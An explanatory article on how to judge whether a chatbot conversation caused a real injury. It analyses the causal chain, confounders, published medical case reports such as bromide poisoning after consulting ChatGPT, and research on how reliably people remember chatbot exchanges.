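# Evidence standards for attributing a real-world injury to a chatbot conversation

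## What it means to say that a conversation caused an injury

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His illness turned out to come from sodium bromide, which he had used in place of table salt for three months. He told his doctors that he had made the swap after consulting ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. They had no record of that conversation, so they could not know what ChatGPT had told him.

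Many people now ask chatbots health questions. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which one in six American adults did so at least once a month. Some of these people later fall ill or hurt themselves, and a relative, a doctor or a journalist connects the injury with the chat. Attribution is the claim that a particular conversation contributed to a particular person's injury. The evidence may be a patient's memory, a transcript, a news story or a court file. To judge what any of these can establish, we first have to break the claim into its parts.

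### The five links

Take an invented case. Ana takes one tablet a day for high blood pressure. She misses a day, asks a chatbot what to do, takes two tablets the next morning, faints on the stairs and breaks her wrist. Anyone who attributes the broken wrist to the chatbot has to support five steps:

1. The conversation took place. Ana asked a chatbot about the missed tablet, and she asked before she took the two.
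2. The chatbot said the thing alleged. The reply told her to double up, and did not tell her to skip the missed tablet or ring a pharmacist.
3. She relied on it. She took two tablets because of the reply, and not because her sister had told her to.
4. The resulting act or belief produced the injury. Two tablets lowered her blood pressure far enough to make her faint. She did not trip on the carpet.
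5. The injury would otherwise have been less likely or less severe. Without the conversation she would probably have taken one tablet and stayed on her feet.

The claim is true only if all five links hold, so modest doubts about each one add up. If an investigator is 80% confident of each link, given the ones before it, the whole chain is only about 33% likely (0.8⁵).

Reliance, meaning that the user acted on what the chatbot said, is the link people most readily take for granted. Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and assigned some of them one of three language models, the systems that run chatbots. The models mentioned at least one relevant condition in roughly 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, but the participants who used them named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. These participants were volunteers with imaginary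 illnesses, and people with real symptoms may well read more carefully. Still, the fact that a chatbot gave advice is weak evidence that the user acted on it.

The last two links are also easy to confuse. If Ana had already been doubling her tablets for years to make up for missed ones, the double dose would still have made her faint, but the conversation would have made no difference.

### Cause as a comparison

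A conversation caused an injury if, without the conversation, the injury would probably not have happened, or would have been milder or come later. This definition is counterfactual because it compares what happened with what would have happened without the conversation. The idea goes back at least to the philosopher David Hume, and according to *Unraveling Causality* it is now the dominant way of thinking about causes in epidemiology, the study of disease in populations.

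Nobody can observe what would have happened without the conversation. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) illustrates the problem with the example of Juanita, who took the cholesterol drug Lipitor for three years and developed diabetes. Both facts are known, but whether the drug caused the diabetes is uncertain. Similarly, a complete recording of Ana's morning would show the question, the reply, the tablets and the fall, but not what she would have done with no chatbot to ask. An investigator has to infer this from her habits, the leaflet in the box and what similar people do, which is why the definition includes the word "probably".

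The comparison also needs a stated alternative. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* points out that smoking a pack a day can cause lung cancer compared with not smoking, and can prevent it compared with smoking two packs. For Ana, the alternative might be no advice at all, a web search, a call to a pharmacist, or a better reply from the same chatbot. If a web search would have turned up the same bad advice, the conversation made no difference compared with searching, but a large difference compared with calling the pharmacist. For attribution, the natural alternative is whatever the same person, with the same problem on the same day, would have done without the chatbot. The comparison with a better reply also matters, but for deciding whether the product was at fault.

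This test has a known gap. If Ana's sister and the chatbot both told her to double up, and either would have been enough, then removing only one of them changes nothing. By a literal reading of the test, neither influenced her. Investigators who meet such a case should describe both influences and say that the test cannot separate them.

### Triggering, worsening, bringing forward, or merely appearing

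"The chatbot caused it" can mean several things, and they differ in what would have happened without the conversation.

| Role of the conversation | Without it | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| It triggered the injury | No injury | On one tablet she does not faint |
| It worsened the injury | A milder injury | A stomach bug makes her faint anyway, but she comes round sooner and only bruises her wrist |
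| It brought the injury forward | The same injury, later | An undiagnosed heart condition makes her faint the following month |
| It merely appears in the story | The same injury at the same time | She already felt faint, and that is why she asked the chatbot |

The attribution fails only in the last row. A conversation that made an injury happen sooner still contributed to it, because the injury would have been less likely at that moment without the conversation. *Are social causes so different from all other causes?* quotes a textbook definition by the epidemiologists Rothman and Greenland that also depends on timing, in which a cause is something necessary for the disease to occur when it did. For deaths, the question has to be about timing. Everyone dies eventually, so, as Dawid and Musio note, nobody can say that a person would never have died without some exposure.

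The distinctions matter most for psychosis, a state in which a person loses touch with reality, often through delusions. López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* reports the possibilities described by Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco. Heavy chatbot use might trigger psychosis in someone who was not otherwise heading for it. In someone who was, it might worsen the illness or bring it on sooner. Heavy use might also be a symptom, like the many showers that one of Sarma's patients takes when becoming manic, which do not cause the mania.

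Even a chatbot that features in a person's delusion may have done little to cause it. People have long built new technology into their delusions. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, propose that chatbots differ from older technology because they respond to the user, and so may help to construct the belief. This is a hypothesis about chatbots in general, so a claim about a particular case still needs evidence that the chatbot helped to construct that person's belief.

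### General and specific causation

General causation means that a kind of exposure can cause a kind of injury, and specific causation means that it did so in a particular person. The court considered the two separately in the Lipitor litigation, which Dawid and Musio use as their running example. More than three thousand women sued the manufacturer, Pfizer, alleging that the drug had caused their diabetes. The court held that they had not established general causation for daily doses of 10, 20 or 40 mg. It left that question open for 80 mg, but held that the two women chosen as test cases had not established specific causation.

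For some injuries, the general question is easy to answer. A legal text on the website of the National Academies gives the example of a car passenger with a broken limb. Everyone knows that a crash can break bones, and other explanations are easy to exclude. Bromide is nearly as simple in this respect, because doctors have known for a century that it can cause psychosis. The link from the chatbot to the bromide still needs proof. When psychosis occurs without a poison, even the general question is unsettled. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), who published a case of new-onset psychosis in a chatbot user, write that it remains unclear to what extent such reports reflect new illness or a worsening of existing illness.

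Group figures can set a minimum for the probability that an exposure caused one person's injury. Suppose that of 1,000 people like Ana who take one tablet, 10 faint that day, and of 1,000 who take two, 30 faint. At most 10 of those 30 would have fainted anyway, so for a person who took two and fainted, the probability that the second tablet was responsible is at least 20 in 30, or 67%. Dawid and Musio give the general rule that the probability of causation is at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR, the risk ratio, is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it (here 3). If only 15 of the people who took two had fainted, the ratio would be 1.5 and the minimum 33%. The true probability could be much higher, because the second tablet might have prevented fainting in some people who would have fainted after one. A low ratio therefore neither proves nor disproves causation in an individual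 case.

The rule assumes that Ana resembles the people in the study, and that those who took two tablets were not already more prone to fainting. It also covers only the step from tablets to fainting. To assess the step from chatting to injury, one would need injury rates among comparable people who did and did not have such conversations. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, call for clinicians to start collecting such data for mental health.

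### Confounders

A confounder is another factor that could explain both the chatbot use and the injury. Suppose a stomach bug made Ana forget her tablet, so she consulted the chatbot, and also left her dehydrated, so she fainted. The chat and the fall would then occur together even if the reply was harmless. A hot day could also explain the fall, but it wouldn't explain the chat, so it is an alternative cause and not a confounder. An investigator still has to consider it.

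Published psychosis cases have many possible confounders and alternative causes. The woman whom Pierre and colleagues treated had no history of psychosis, but López González reports that she had slept badly, took prescribed stimulants and had a tendency to magical thinking. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* concerns a man who had turned to the chatbot to make sense of a psychedelic experience, so the drug implicated in his diagnosis also led him to use the chatbot.

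Lack of sleep is harder to classify. If insomnia came first and led to long nights with the chatbot, it is a confounder. If the long nights caused the insomnia, it is a step in the chain from conversation to injury, and an investigator who dismisses it as an "alternative explanation" leaves out part of the effect. Investigators can distinguish the two only by the order of events. In Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, Columbia University psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum advised colleagues to rely on careful timelines and history-taking, and warned that it may be hard to tell in a single case whether a chatbot triggered an episode or amplified one already under way.

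### Attribution, blame and liability

Attribution is a claim about what happened. Blame adds a judgement that someone should have acted differently, and legal liability adds the rules of a particular legal system. Attribution can be correct when blame is not, and the reverse. If the chatbot correctly told Ana to skip the missed tablet and she misread it, the conversation contributed to her fall, but its developer may have done nothing wrong. If it gave her reckless advice and she ignored it, the developer may deserve criticism, but her broken wrist is not evidence for that criticism. Ana's own decision to swallow two tablets does not rule out the chatbot as a cause, because an injury usually has several causes and each of them can pass the counterfactual test.

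Doctors' statements about cause need particular care. *Reference Guide on Medical Testimony* (Wong, Gostin and Cabrera, 2025), a chapter written for American judges, explains that physicians often work with several hypotheses at once and don't have to meet a standard of proof, because their aim is to choose a treatment. A doctor who writes that an illness followed a chatbot's advice has usually not tested the advice against other possible causes as a court would.

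### Why the same question gets different answers

The second link, what the chatbot said, is harder to check than what a reference book says because a chatbot can reply differently to the same message. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a setting called temperature controls how far these picks stray from the most likely token. Suppose that, after Ana's question, "skip" has a 93% chance of coming next and "take" has 7%. About seven of every hundred people who send the same message would get a reply that begins with "take", and the rest of the reply would have to fit that word.

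The randomness is deliberate because it makes the text more varied and natural. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that some of it persists even with the temperature at zero, because of how the hardware and software run. Overall performance can still be stable. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a success rate close to 96% in each of three runs on one programming task, although individual outputs could differ. A stable average doesn't rule out an unusual reply to one person. Bean and colleagues found two participants who had sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, while the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

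Besides chance, a chatbot's replies depend on the model version and the earlier messages in the conversation. Developers replace their models, often under the same product name. Morrin and colleagues describe an OpenAI test of conversations about suicide and self-harm in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation grew longer, while the October version was more consistent. That result also shows the effect of earlier messages. The model computes its probabilities from the whole conversation so far, so a question at the end of a long exchange is a different input from the same question asked at the start.

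Stored memory lets a remark in one conversation affect replies in later ones. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. If Ana had told the chatbot months earlier that she hated missing doses, that remark could have shaped the reply about her tablets without appearing in that conversation. ChatGPT can list the sources it used for a personalised reply, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the list may not show every factor.

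### Too weak a standard, and too strict a one

A weak standard would blame the chatbot for any injury that followed a relevant conversation. So many people ask chatbots about their health that many injuries will follow a conversation by coincidence. Many more will follow one because people consult chatbots when they already feel unwell. If a doctor wrongly blames the chatbot for an injury that a heart condition caused, the condition may go undiagnosed. The developer may also rewrite a reply that did no harm.

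An impossible standard does harm that is harder to notice. No one can be certain what would have happened without the chatbot, just as no one can be certain what would have happened without a drug, so requiring certainty rejects every case in advance. Accepting only transcripts as evidence would exclude everyone who deleted a chat, and requiring population studies first would exclude the earliest cases, which might prompt such studies. Real injuries would then go unrecorded and their causes uncorrected. Investigating a past harm is useful even though the past cannot be changed. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) argues, in the case of teenage mental health, that ruling out rival explanations for a past harm can raise confidence that acting on the suspected cause would help.

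The workable approach is to match the strength of the claim to the evidence, as drug-safety reviewers do when they grade suspected reactions on a causality scale, and to do this separately for each link in the causal chain. Ana's doctor, who had a blood-pressure reading and a half-empty packet but no transcript, could honestly write that the double dose probably caused the faint and that a chatbot possibly led to the double dose.

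## A published case without a transcript: bromide poisoning after consulting ChatGPT

In the bromide case, the evidence for the poisoning is far better than the evidence for the conversation. A laboratory measured the bromide in the man's blood, but he is the only source for the conversation. His doctors published *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* in August 2025, and they were open about what they did not know. The case is therefore a fair test of how much a careful clinical account can establish without a transcript, the stored text of a conversation.

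### The illness

The patient had no psychiatric or medical history, and at the emergency department he reported taking no medicines or supplements. His physical and neurological examinations were normal, as were tests for drugs and alcohol. But his blood level of chloride, which together with sodium makes up table salt, was 126 mmol/L, above the normal range of 98 to 108.

The man's anion gap showed that something was wrong with that reading. The anion gap is the sodium in the blood, which carries a positive charge, minus the chloride and bicarbonate, which carry negative charges. It is normally a small positive number because blood also contains negative substances that the calculation leaves out. His was 141 − 126 − 36 = −21. Blood as a whole has no net charge, so a gap that far below zero suggests a faulty measurement.

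The hospital's chloride test uses an electrode that also responds to bromide, which is chemically similar. *Bromisoval-induced bromism with status epilepticus mimicking Wernicke's encephalopathy*, an account of two other poisonings, explains that these electrodes respond more strongly to bromide than to chloride. A moderate amount of bromide can therefore look like a large excess of chloride. Salicylates (aspirin and related drugs) and blood fats can also distort the reading, but the man's levels of both were normal. After talking to poison control, the doctors concluded that bromism, or bromide poisoning, was the most likely cause.

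During his first day in hospital the man grew more paranoid, saw and heard things that were not there, and tried to escape. The doctors put him under an involuntary psychiatric hold and treated him with intravenous fluids and risperidone, an antipsychotic. Over a three-week stay his chloride reading and anion gap returned to normal and the psychosis eased. He came off risperidone before he went home and was still stable two weeks later. A dedicated test measured his bromide level at 1700 mg/L, more than 230 times the upper limit of the reference range (0.9 to 7.3 mg/L).

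He explained what he had done only as he improved. He had read about the harms of table salt and was surprised to find literature only on reducing sodium. He had studied nutrition at college, and he decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt.

### Evidence that the bromide made him ill

The fourth link, from the act to the injury, is the best supported of the five. In the early 20th century, bromide may have contributed to up to 8% of psychiatric admissions, because many over-the-counter medicines contained it. The man's bromide level was well within the range that has made other people ill. *Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide*, a review by the European Food Safety Authority, describes infants who developed skin eruptions or other adverse effects at blood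 levels of 890 to 1230 mg/L.

The order of discovery also helps. According to the case report, the doctors identified bromide as the likely cause from blood tests before they heard about the sodium bromide. If so, the laboratory and the patient are two separate sources for the same fact. But Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025), a commentary by a psychiatrist who had once helped treat another bromism patient, says the laboratory results made sense only after the exposure came to light. In either case, the measured bromide level does not depend on anyone's memory.

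The commentary lists several other sources of bromide, including cough medicines, some soft drinks and Dead Sea salt, but the cases it describes in detail involved very large quantities. One person drank two to four litres of cola a day, and the psychiatrist's own patient took six or seven bottles a day of Bromo-Seltzer, a stomach remedy that then contained bromide. Three months of using bromide in place of table salt is a much simpler explanation for the poisoning in the ChatGPT case.

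A few doubts remain about the psychosis. The doctors gave an antipsychotic while they were flushing out the bromide, so his recovery cannot show which of the two helped, although it counts for something that he stayed well without the drug. He also lacked vitamin B12, a deficiency that can itself cause psychiatric symptoms. And he distilled his own water at home. According to the commentary, that habit alone would make any psychiatrist ask about earlier paranoia, or about orthorexia, an unhealthy fixation on eating healthily. (The commentary adds that he feared the water was contaminated, a motive that the case report does not give.)

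If he was already somewhat paranoid, bromide may have worsened a psychosis that had begun without it. A fixation on pure food would be a confounder, because it could have led him to ask ChatGPT about salt and also to adopt some dangerous diet, whether or not he consulted ChatGPT.

### Evidence that the conversation took place

Only the man's word supports the first link. His claim is plausible, but he made it late, while recovering from a psychosis, and he had earlier told the same doctors that he took no supplements. That earlier answer left out the most important fact in the case, though it may have been honest, because someone who uses a salt substitute may not think of it as a supplement.

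The doctors did not know which version of ChatGPT he had used. They inferred from the timeline that it was either 3.5 or 4.0, which is reasonable, but readers cannot check this because the doctors published no date for the chat, the purchase or the admission. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that, when asked about the case, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the terms of service, which state that the product is not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. That response addresses responsibility but neither confirms nor disputes that the conversation happened.

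### "Such as cleaning"

The case report covers the second link, what ChatGPT told the man, in half a sentence. The doctors write that he had read in his consultation with ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". It is unclear whose caveat this is.

The caveat that the swap was likely meant for another purpose may have come from ChatGPT, in which case the reply stated a chemical fact in its proper context and the man applied it to his food anyway. It may also have come from the patient, who either understood this at the time or worked it out in hospital, once he knew what bromide had done to him. Or the doctors may have added it as a guess at what kind of statement he had seen. The word "likely" fits this last explanation best, because someone reporting a clearly stated purpose would not need to guess, but a patient with a hazy memory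 might hedge in the same way.

Later accounts treat the question as settled but offer no new evidence. Health Tech World's *Journal warns against using ChatGPT for health* describes the man as taking the bromide despite having read the caveat. A doctor's column in The Mining Journal, *Urology pearls when AI advice turns toxic* (2025), presents the point about cleaning as the doctor's own.

The caveat matters more for blame than for attribution. A chatbot gives dangerous advice if it recommends bromide as a seasoning, but if it lists bromide among the substances that can replace chloride in a cleaning product, it gives, at worst, an incomplete answer to a person whose purpose it may not have known.

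The man's question is also missing, and the reply is hard to judge without it. Bromide is a sensible answer if he asked a chemistry question, such as "What can replace chloride?", but a terrible one if he asked "What can I put on my food instead of salt?" When the doctors later asked ChatGPT 3.5 a question of the first kind, the reply included bromide, but nobody knows which kind the patient had asked.

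### His own reading and his own plan

The case for reliance, the third link, looks fairly strong if the second link holds. Hardly anyone buys sodium bromide for the kitchen, so if ChatGPT named it and he then ordered it, coincidence is unlikely. The case would be weaker if he had already come across bromide in his reading and gone to ChatGPT to check the idea.

The plan to give up chloride seems to have been the patient's own. By his account, it grew out of what he had read about salt and what he had studied at college, and he consulted ChatGPT when he was looking for a way to carry it out. If so, ChatGPT contributed at most the choice of substitute. That is still a large contribution, because the substitute poisoned him. But nothing in the case report supports the claim that ChatGPT persuaded a healthy man to stop eating salt.

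The fifth link depends on what he would have done without a chatbot. He might have given up or eaten less salt. The usual salt substitute, potassium chloride, would not have helped, since it contains the chloride he wanted to avoid. He might also have found bromide by himself. *Bromide of Sodium*, a short medical notice from December 1871 about treating epilepsy, describes the compound as tasting very like common salt and suggests mixing it into food such as bread, butter and eggs. There is no sign that the man ever saw the notice, but it shows that the idea was in print long before chatbots and that a determined reader could have found it.

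His doctors instead compared ChatGPT with a medical expert, who they wrote would be very unlikely to mention sodium bromide to a patient who wanted a substitute for table salt. They are surely right, and this is a fair criticism of the product if ChatGPT did what the patient described. But nothing in the case report suggests that he would otherwise have asked a medical expert. He designed his own dietary experiment and ordered the chemical online, so he might just as well have used a search engine.

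The combined evidence makes it close to certain that sodium bromide poisoned him. It is plausible, and perhaps more likely than not, that ChatGPT led him to choose it, but the only evidence for that is his own account. The doctors' wording mostly reflects this difference in certainty. Their title uses "influenced by", their abstract uses "after consulting", and in their discussion they write that AI "can potentially contribute" to avoidable harm.

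### What case reports are for

The main use of a case report is to alert other doctors to something new, and medical journals do not expect it to prove cause and effect. Riley, Barber and colleagues, in *CARE 2013 Explanations and Elaborations*, give two famous examples. In 1961 *The Lancet* published a letter about birth defects in babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, a sedative also used against nausea in pregnancy. In 1981 a public-health bulletin described five patients with a rare pneumonia, whose cases turned out to be an early sign of AIDS. In both cases a few observations justified a search for more. A pattern in reports that justifies investigation but does not show cause is called a signal.

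Doctors write up the patients who surprise them, so published cases tend to be unusual. This makes case reports useful as warnings but poor measures of risk. Kelly, Arellano and colleagues (2007), in *Guidelines for Submitting Adverse Event Reports for Publication*, add that nobody knows what share of all such events gets reported, or how many people had the exposure and came to no harm. The bromide case therefore cannot show how often ChatGPT's answers about salt hurt people, but it can prompt a doctor who sees an unexplained psychosis and an odd chloride reading to ask about bromide and where the patient got the idea to take it.

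A case report can only do this well if it is complete, and many are not. *The CARE guidelines* (Gagnier, Kienle and colleagues, 2013) cites a review of 1,316 case reports from four emergency-medicine journals, which found that more than half of the reports lacked information about the main treatment. To address such gaps, 27 people recruited for their experience with case reports or reporting guidelines agreed on the 13-item CARE (CAse REport) checklist. Its items include the patient's history, a timeline, the diagnostic reasoning, the follow-up and, where possible, the patient's own perspective. Journals have been slow to require it. *The reporting requirements of case reports* examined the instructions to authors at 50 journals that publish many case reports, and found that 76% offered no reporting guideline and only 10% required CARE.

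CARE concerns the quality of the information, which Gagnier and colleagues deliberately kept separate from any judgement about cause. The guidelines by Kelly and colleagues, endorsed by two international drug safety societies, come closer to the question of attribution. They sort the details of a suspected drug reaction into three tiers: required, highly desirable, and to be included if relevant. The required details include the drug's name, the approximate dose, how long the patient took it before the reaction, and the evidence for and against a causal link.

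Their model report shows how cautious a well-documented claim can be. In it, a fictional 75-year-old man develops liver damage about four weeks after starting a new painkiller, "drug X". His liver enzymes are ten times the upper limit of normal. He stops taking drug X, and within a month the two main enzymes are back to normal, even though he keeps taking his other medicines. Tests show no current viral hepatitis. Despite this evidence, the report's conclusion is only that a relationship between the drug and the illness is "plausible".

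### The bromide and the conversation against the same checklist

By these standards, the bromism report is a good account of a poisoning. It covers the patient's history, the laboratory values with their normal ranges, the alternatives the doctors considered, the treatment, the outcome and earlier cases in the literature. However, it states how long the patient used sodium bromide but not his daily dose, which Kelly and colleagues require. It also omits the seller and brand, although Riley and colleagues ask for the manufacturer and brand in any report about harm.

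The gaps are much larger if the conversation is also treated as an exposure. Both sets of guidelines predate ChatGPT, and neither mentions chatbots, so the last column of this table is an adaptation.

| What the guidelines ask for | Sodium bromide | The conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the product | Compound named, no brand or seller | ChatGPT, version 3.5 or 4.0 by inference |
| Amount and duration | Three months, no daily amount | No wording, and no number or length of chats |
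| Timing | Symptoms "recently" noticed, no dates | Before he began using bromide, no date |
| Level in the blood | 1700 mg/L | No counterpart |
| Other exposures | Tests for drugs, alcohol and salicylates | His reading mentioned, but no titles |
| Effect of stopping | Recovery, with an antipsychotic as well | No counterpart once he had acted on the advice |
| Patient's perspective | The doctors' paraphrase | The doctors' paraphrase, and no other source |

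Two of these items have no real equivalent for a conversation. A blood test can show that a drug reached the patient even if he denies taking it, but no test of the body can detect a chat. A transcript is the nearest thing, and it records what appeared on the screen without showing what the person took from it. Stopping the exposure, which drug-safety reviewers call dechallenge, does not carry over either. A patient can stop taking bromide and recover, but by then the chatbot's advice has already had its effect, and closing the app does not undo it. (A months-long conversation that feeds a delusion may be different, because there the exposure continues.)

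The other items do carry over, and the doctors could have supplied some of them. Dates are awkward because CARE asks for a timeline with specific dates and times, but Riley and colleagues also reproduce American privacy guidance under which authors should leave out dates of admission and discharge. The number of days between events is enough for most illnesses, but in a chatbot case the calendar date also matters because it helps to show which model was in use. Giving the month of the conversation might be a workable compromise.

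Kelly and colleagues want authors to explain whether missing recommended information was unavailable or merely unreported, a rule that would have been especially useful here. In the bromism report, the doctors disclose that they had no access to the conversation log but do not explain why. The man may have deleted the chat, declined to share it or lost his account, or perhaps nobody asked him until it was too late. These possibilities affect his credibility differently, and if he declined to share the chat, the record might still exist.

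A bigger problem is that a report could meet every item on both lists and still contain nothing about what the chatbot said. The CARE checklist has no item for a transcript. The bromism report includes its admission about the log because the doctors thought to add it.

### Other published cases

In a Swiss case published the year before, by contrast, the doctors had the chat log. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 63-year-old man who had episodes of double vision in the days after a catheter procedure for an irregular heartbeat. The specialist who performed the procedure called the symptoms harmless and advised him to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if they came back. When they did, he consulted ChatGPT 3.5 and stayed at home. About 24 hours later, after a third episode, he called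 an ambulance. Doctors diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a temporary interruption of the blood supply to the brain that can precede a stroke. He went home after two days with no lasting damage.

The doctors printed part of the log, which largely settles the first two links. The man had asked whether visual disturbance was possible after catheter ablation, the procedure he had undergone. He did not mention that he had the symptom himself, that it had returned, or that he was worried about a stroke. ChatGPT replied that it was possible, listed some causes, and added that most such disturbances soon pass. The printed excerpt does not mention stroke, but it includes advice to tell the attending physician about any visual disturbance.

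Readers can see the exchange for themselves and disagree with the paper's account of it. The abstract refers to "an erroneous ChatGPT diagnosis", but the reply was a general answer to a general question. Its advice to tell a doctor was sound, though it conveyed far too little urgency. The word "caused" in the title is also doubtful. The man already suspected a stroke, and he told the doctors he had hoped ChatGPT would offer a milder explanation and save him the trip. A specialist had reassured him once before. He might well have waited another day without the chatbot, and we can't tell from the log whether he would have. The Swiss doctors had much better evidence about the conversation than the American doctors did, but they made a stronger causal claim than that evidence supports.

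Doctors have also begun to publish cases in which a chatbot seems to have helped, and these have the same problem. *Overcoming Normalcy Bias in Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Ikeda, Oyamada and Hayashi, 2026) describes a man in Japan in his early sixties who had chest discomfort, toothache and cold sweats, which he attributed to a dental problem or tiredness. He typed his symptoms into an AI system, which told him to contact emergency services immediately. He was having a heart attack, and doctors reopened the artery in time.

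The timing is far better documented than in the bromide case. Symptoms began at 11:40, the advice came at about 11:45, and the man told his family to call for help at 11:51. But Ikeda and colleagues do not name the AI system, reproduce the exchange or mention having seen a log. They accurately write that the advice "directly preceded" his change of mind. Their claim that the case "demonstrates" a distinct role for AI in emergencies goes further. He asked for help only eleven minutes after his symptoms began, and a man with chest discomfort and a cold sweat might have called an ambulance at noon anyway. In that case, the chatbot brought the call forward by a few minutes.

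Data on similar patients can help in judging such a claim. *Generative Artificial Intelligence as a First Responder in Adolescent Testicular Torsion* (2026) credits a chatbot with getting a boy to hospital promptly with a twisted testicle, which surgeons need to treat within about six hours. It also cites audit data suggesting that around 73% of boys with the condition reach hospital within that time. The chatbot may have been the reason this boy, who was reportedly embarrassed and inclined to wait, went promptly. But most boys arrive in time anyway, so his prompt arrival is weak evidence that the chatbot caused it.

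## How far memory of a conversation can be trusted

Many claims that a chatbot hurt someone begin as recall-based reports, which rest on the memory of the user or someone close to the user, with no transcript. The bromide patient's story of consulting ChatGPT is an example. Honest people make mistakes in such reports, in patterns that psychologists have studied for decades. These mistakes can exaggerate or hide a chatbot's part in an injury.

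### Gist and wording

Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tell Me What I Missed* that people remember an event by rebuilding it from partial traces and filling the gaps with general knowledge. The rebuilt version is often right about the main points. For *Remembering conversation in group settings*, researchers asked people to recall what was said in a group and who said it. Among the 8,825 points that participants recalled correctly and credited to someone, they named the right person 96.5% of the time when they had been the speaker, 96.1% when they had been the one addressed, and 90.0% when they had only overheard.

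These figures leave out everything the participants forgot. They also concern paraphrases. Someone who wrote that another participant "said she also likes musicals" had recalled the point, but not necessarily the exact words.

A paraphrase is good enough for a conversation about musicals but often not for medical advice, because omitting a single qualification can make it dangerous. Suppose the chatbot told Ana, the invented patient who fainted after a double dose, to take the missed tablet when she remembered it unless the next one was nearly due. A week after her fall, she might recall only that it told her to take the missed tablet, which is bad advice for someone who doesn't remember the tablet until the next morning. The bromide case has the same weakness, because nobody knows whether the remark about cleaning came from ChatGPT.

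People can also fail to recall a chatbot's advice right after receiving it. The volunteers whom Bean and colleagues tested often failed to name a condition that the chatbot had just mentioned, either because they forgot it or because they never took it in. What people learn with a chatbot's help may not last, either. *ChatGPT acts as a "cognitive crutch" that weakens memory, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which students who relied on AI to study new material tended to remember less of it weeks later.

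Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was, also changes memory. After the fall, the reply about the tablets may seem obviously reckless to Ana, and she may remember it as blunter than it was. Relatives are prone to this bias too. A son whose father ends up in a psychiatric ward may look back on months of phone use and see a steady decline that nobody noticed at the time.

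### Whose idea was it?

*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) found that it is hard to remember who contributed what to a chat when the person and the chatbot work on the same idea. In the study, 184 people thought up short solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each solution. They did half of each task alone and half with a chatbot. About a week later, they saw their own 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen, and said whether they remembered working on each one and, if so, whether AI had helped with the idea and with the sentence.

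The participants recognised 86.9% of their own items. They also claimed to remember about a quarter of the items they had not seen, and nearly 40% of those about a problem they had worked on. Overall, they correctly identified the source of the idea in 65.8% of cases and the source of the sentence in 72.8%.

Participants were worst at identifying the source of an idea when they and the chatbot had shared the work. If the chatbot had supplied the idea and the participant had written it up, they were right only about 38% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss, and they mostly took the chatbot's idea for their own. If the participant had supplied the idea and the chatbot had written it up, they were right about 64% of the time. In the other third or so of cases, they credited AI with a share in an idea that was theirs alone.

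Both mistakes matter for attribution. A person who takes up a chatbot's suggestion and works out the details may later remember the whole plan as their own. If the plan goes wrong, nobody will suspect the chatbot, and doctors will never record it as a chatbot case. Conversely, a person who brings a strange theory to a chatbot and gets back pages of fluent elaboration may later remember the theory as the chatbot's.

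Confidence was a poor guide to which memories were right. Participants rated their confidence about the source of an idea at 81 out of 100 on average, but the correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.115 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). For the chatbot's ideas that participants had written up themselves, the correlation was slightly negative. A patient who is certain that the idea came from ChatGPT is therefore only a little more likely to be right than one who thinks so.

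For real injuries, the experiment is a better model of people who use a chatbot all day than of someone who asks once about a frightening symptom. The participants did dozens of similar small tasks in one sitting, with nothing at stake, and switched between working alone and working with AI. Someone who asks once has a single exchange to remember, and it probably stands out. By contrast, one user whose logs researchers later studied had exchanged more than 121,000 messages over 583 days, and nobody could keep track of who first said what in a conversation of that size.

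### Questions that change the answer

The way an interviewer words a question can alter what a witness remembers. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment by Loftus and Palmer (1974), in which people judged and recalled a car crash differently depending on whether a question about it used the word "hit" or "smashed".

Chatbots seem especially likely to plant false memories. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) describes an experiment in which 200 people watched a video of a crime. Some then answered questions from a written survey, a scripted chatbot or a chatbot that ran on a language model. Five of the questions were misleading. The rate of false memories immediately afterwards was 21.6% with the survey, 26.8% with the scripted chatbot and 36.4% with the language model, more than three times the rate in a control group. The researchers suggest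 that the language model strengthened the errors by giving instant feedback on people's answers.

A chatbot can increase false memories without asking any questions. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article, and some then talked to a chatbot that slipped false details into the conversation. These details increased false memories. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, the researchers tested people immediately, and the article had no personal importance to them. People may be harder to mislead about events in their own lives.

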